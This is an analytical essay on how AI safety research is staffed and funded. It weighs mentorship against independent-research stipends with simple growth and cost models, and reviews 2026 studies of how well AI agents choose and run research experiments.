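In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo (2023) called alignment "mentorship-constrained". He told people with little research experience to find the best mentor they could, even one who did not yet work on alignment. He accepted that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, and advised anyone attempting this to choose research with quick feedback. *How to succeed as an early stage researcher* similarly treats an experienced researcher's willingness to supervise a project as a very strong reason to choose it.

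Hobbhahn's *Some advice on independent research* (2022), which draws on about a year of doing such research alongside his PhD, describes an apparent paradox. Organisations would want to hire anyone who can set a good agenda and carry it out alone, and people who can't do that are unlikely to do good research on their own. On this reasoning, hardly anybody should be an independent researcher.

The paradox assumes that organisations hire everyone who is good enough. A team that lacks money, a supervisor or permission to expand also turns away people who could work alone. Hobbhahn recognised this case, and also made exceptions for people who don't want a full-time job and for those whose agenda no organisation shares, such as John Wentworth. Wentworth has since supervised many MATS fellows, so some independent researchers eventually become mentors.

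Most newcomers aren't in Wentworth's position. Hobbhahn described how he imagined a typical grant. A newcomer proposes a plausible project and gets the money. Obstacles turn out to be more serious than expected, so the newcomer shrinks the project twice, eventually to a small part of the original question. As the money runs out, they publish unfinished work, receive some encouragement and move on, dissatisfied. A supervisor might have noticed the obstacles in the proposal, or suggested abandoning the project in the second month.

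Hobbhahn advised grantees to get the criticism themselves by sending a two- or three-page plan to experienced researchers before starting and by looking for collaborators. He also urged them to decide whether they mainly wanted to produce new results or to learn, since many people who planned research would do better to replicate existing work first. Funders could ask applicants the same question. A stipend for learning might succeed without producing anything new, but it would be hard to justify if a fellowship could teach the same skills faster.

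### Independence from AI companies

Linch Zhang, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, has defended independent research on two grounds. A stipend can support researchers between a fellowship and a job, while they do useful work and build a record to show employers. Independent researchers can also act as a check on AI companies, because people with other sources of money can speak more freely. The companies employ many of the field's technical researchers, and someone who hopes to work for one may hesitate to criticise it.

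These two aims conflict in practice. A person on a six-month stipend who is applying to Anthropic has almost as much reason to avoid offending Anthropic as an employee does. People who don't want a job at the companies and have funding for several years are best placed to criticise them. If independence is the aim, a few long grants to established researchers would achieve more than many short ones to newcomers. A nonprofit such as METR may do even better, because it can negotiate access to company systems that an individual would probably not get.

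Researchers' independence also depends on who funds them. Caleb Parikh wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's closing post that funders were working out how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Many of these donors presumably hold shares whose value depends on their employer's success, though they may still want honest criticism. A researcher who lives on their donations doesn't answer to the company's managers, but still depends partly on the company's success for income.

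Growing the field can also supply AI companies with staff for work other than safety. A commenter on Kidd's essay, who helped run recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute between 2018 and 2020, said the workshops had their clearest effect on a participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety and left having decided to work on it. A few months later, that person took a job at OpenAI making its systems more capable. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni do such work at leading AI companies, while 22% work on safety at for-profit companies. Whether the 22% count as a success depends on how much a safety team can change what its company does. Stipends let people who doubt that safety teams have much influence continue their research elsewhere.

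### An illustrative model of supervision

The disagreement about supervision is partly about numbers, and a simple model can show which ones matter. The figures that follow are invented. Suppose each senior researcher trains *k* juniors at a time, training takes *T* years on average, and a share *p* of the juniors become seniors who can train others. Each senior then produces *pk/T* new seniors a year, so the senior group grows at that rate.

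| | Optimistic case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors per senior (*k*) | 3 | 2 |
| Years of training (*T*) | 3 | 4 |
| Share who become seniors (*p*) | 50% | 30% |
| Growth in seniors per year (*pk/T*) | 50% | 15% |
| Seniors after five years, starting from 100 | about 760 | about 200 |
| Years until there are ten times as many | about 6 | about 16 |

The formula assumes that some juniors finish early and others late. If everyone needs exactly *T* years, growth falls from 50% to about 36% in the optimistic case and from 15% to about 12% in the pessimistic one. The formula also leaves out departures. If 10% of seniors left each year, growth would fall from 50% to 40% in the optimistic case and from 15% to 5% in the pessimistic one. In a slowly growing field, keeping senior researchers is therefore at least as important as training new ones.

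Kidd's figure of 25% annual growth in working researchers lies between the two cases. Hobbhahn wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, more than tripling each year. Training that takes three or four years can't supply enough supervisors for that, however many organisations people start. Growth that fast would require roughly four juniors per senior, a single year of training, and half of the juniors then supervising others. Hobbhahn expected fairly junior people to make good mentors early on, especially if they had managed people elsewhere. If he is right, *T* is much shorter than in the table, and the shortage of supervisors results partly from employers' standards.

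Giving each senior more juniors may not speed up growth, because each junior gets less attention. If a senior takes five juniors instead of three and the share who become seniors falls from 50% to 30% as a result, growth stays at 50%. Sharing supervision with research managers might prevent that drop.

New organisations speed up growth only if they cause seniors to supervise more people. A senior who leaves a team of three to lead another team of three does not change growth in the model. But suppose that 20 of 100 seniors work at companies whose headcount rules prevent them from supervising anyone, while the other 80 have three juniors each. The average is then 2.4 juniors per senior, and growth in the optimistic case is 40%. If those 20 moved to new organisations and took on three juniors each, growth would rise to 50%. This is the best argument for Hobbhahn's proposal, and it applies to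 founders who were not supervising anyone before. For a group of recent fellows with no senior member, the effect on growth depends on whether they can train each other.

Stipends add seniors only as far as people can learn to supervise without having had a supervisor. Suppose 50 people work independently for three years and one in ten becomes a senior. That adds fewer than two seniors a year, compared with 15 a year from 100 supervising seniors in the pessimistic case. At $100,000 per person a year, the stipends would cost about $3 million per additional senior, or $1 million if three in ten succeeded. A short stipend that keeps a trained person in the field until a supervised job opens could be far cheaper per additional senior, because it raises *p* for someone a mentor has already trained.

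### What $1 million in stipends buys

A stipend also pays for research, even if the recipient never supervises anyone. At $100,000 a year, $1 million buys ten person-years. If half of this work would not have happened without the grants, and an unsupervised year is worth 40% of a supervised one, the $1 million buys the equivalent of two additional supervised years (10 × 0.5 × 0.4), at $500,000 each.

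The result is proportional to each of these assumptions, so the most uncertain one matters most. The ranges in the next table are guesses, but they are wide enough to include most views.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Supervised years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that is additional (50%) | 10% | 90% | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Worth of an unsupervised year (40%) | 20% | 80% | 1 to 4 |
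| Cost of a person-year ($100,000) | $150,000 | $60,000 | 1.3 to 3.3 |

The additional share makes the biggest difference, and estimates from other sciences can't determine it. It varies between applicants and over time. Someone whose alternative is an unrelated software job adds a full year of research, while someone with savings who would have done the same project anyway adds none. A grant can also reduce the total amount of research. If one of the ten person-years goes to somebody who would otherwise have taken a supervised research job, that person's year is worth 0.4 instead of 1, which cuts the total from 2 to 1.4.

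Jobs cost more than stipends. If an employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $1 million pays for four supervised years, twice what the stipends buy. But those years may not all be additional either. An organisation with an available supervisor and no money would spend the whole grant on hiring, so all four years would be additional. One with money but no available supervisors might save the grant or spend it on someone it was going to hire anyway. If half of the paid time is additional, the grant adds two years, the same as stipends. In 2024, small organisations were mostly short of money and larger ones short of managers. If that is still true, donors should prefer small organisations with good leaders to stipends, and stipends to a large organisation that can't say who would supervise the new staff.

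Hobbhahn's starter packages initially give a donor about as much research per dollar as stipends do. At $200,000 per person per year, $1 million pays for five person-years. If half of those would not have happened without the grant, and working in a group makes each worth 70% of a supervised year, the donor gets the equivalent of 1.75 supervised years. The argument for paying more per person is that a group may become an organisation that later employs others. EA Funds is betting on this, but the bet can succeed only if other funders pay for the later growth.

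Paying for some supervision might be a cheap way to improve stipends. Suppose a funder adds $20,000 a year to each stipend to pay an experienced researcher $200 an hour, which buys about two hours of advice a week. The same $1 million now supports 8.3 person-years. If the advice raises the worth of a year from 40% to 60%, the total rises from 2 supervised years to 2.5. The advice breaks even at 48%. The difficulty is finding advisers who can spare the time without taking it from people they already supervise.

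These averages may be misleading if a few people produce most of the value. EA Funds expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and an occasional success to make up for the rest. Ngo expects most research to fail and a small part to matter a great deal. Suppose the $1 million pays for twenty six-month stipends, and one recipient produces work worth ten supervised years. If there is a 50% chance that the work would not have happened without the grant, it adds five years to the expected total. The other nineteen recipients add 1.9, so one person accounts for more than 70% of the value.

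With a distribution like this, the total depends much more on whether the outstanding person would have found another way to do the work than on whether the average stipend is additional. Exceptional people are also the most likely to get a job or another grant, so the 50% may be too high. If it were zero, the total would fall from 6.9 years to 1.9. The case for stipends therefore depends on funders recognising exceptional people whom employers overlook, perhaps because their ideas are unfashionable or nobody in the field knows them. The total would also fall, to about three years, if one recipient in a hundred were outstanding instead of one in twenty.

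Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same distribution, arguing that employing more researchers adds little because the few who do most of the important work already have jobs. Hobbhahn replied that nobody can reliably predict who the few will be, and that exceptional researchers get more done with a team. He also pointed out that the argument would justify stopping at any size, since a field of 10,000 people would have its own exceptional few. These are good reasons to try many people, but they don't show that each person needs a year of funding, because a shorter, cheaper trial might identify the exceptional ones nearly as well.

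### AI agents and junior researchers

Employers who told MATS in late 2025 that they expected to need fewer juniors also said that senior engineers got much more out of AI agents than juniors did. Experienced engineers noticed and corrected programs that an agent had designed badly. Juniors often accepted the output, so somebody had to rewrite the code later, and an independent newcomer has nobody to do that.

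Training could suffer seriously if seniors give small experiments to agents and take on fewer juniors. With one junior per senior instead of three, growth in the optimistic case falls from 50% to 17%. The field's output might rise at first, because agents are fast and cheap, while the supply of future supervisors shrinks. The sooner AI can also supervise, the less this matters. Someone who starts three or four years of training now may finish when junior jobs are already disappearing, according to employers' forecasts.

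Agents could also help people who work alone. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI models can decide which experiments to run, using 20 models and eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The study compared each model with the best attempt by any of its 24 human experts on the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4. An attempt cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human, including pay. An extra $10,000 on a stipend would buy about 35 such attempts.

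This is a large change for independent researchers, who used to need colleagues or many months to run that many experiments. But the problems came with a clear score to improve, which safety research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with only four problems this could be due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained anything new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the lack of novelty is better explained by the problems than by a difference between people and models. The test also left out the choice of problem, the part of research taste that an unsupervised newcomer most needs.

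Agents did much worse when the question was open. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. AI reviewers had warned them about many of the problems, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. They spent less than half of their budget for model use.

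This closely resembles Hobbhahn's picture of a disappointing grant, in which the researcher keeps shrinking a project they should have abandoned. A newcomer working with an agent could make the same mistake much faster. Kirgis and colleagues tested only two papers, the reviewers knew AI had written the submissions, and companies have since released stronger models. Even so, agents that choose their own questions seem to have a similar weakness. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly turned a sentence or two about a research area into a finished paper. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop, but low on novelty. The study concludes that such agents most need to improve at choosing questions that matter.

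The closest test for AI safety is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which experienced safety researchers scored research proposals written by a model. The test used 92 pairs in which the scorers considered one proposal clearly better. Claude Fable 5 picked the better one 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for guessing. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. This gives a newcomer little reason to trust a model's choice between two six-month projects.

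The researchers' disagreements are just as relevant. Before they discussed the proposals, their agreement was only 53%. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements they felt strongly about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues reached 77% only by leaving out close comparisons. A mentor's opinion of a newcomer's project is therefore less reliable than the advice to find a mentor might suggest, and a single evaluator's rejection of a grant application is also less reliable than it might seem. A conversation between two reviewers could improve many funding decisions with little extra work.

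Agents may change the stipend calculation less than you would expect from their speed, because employees can use them too. If agents double what everyone produces, an unsupervised year is still worth 40% of a supervised one. That percentage rises only if agents provide something that employees already have and independent researchers lack. Agents can now provide much of the engineering help that used to be a good reason to join a team, but they are much less able to recognise when a research question is not worth pursuing. Experienced researchers who already choose good questions therefore have the most to gain from working alone with agents, and a funder could reasonably give them more money for computing and less for assistants. For newcomers, the lack of a supervisor is now a larger part of the difficulty of working independently.
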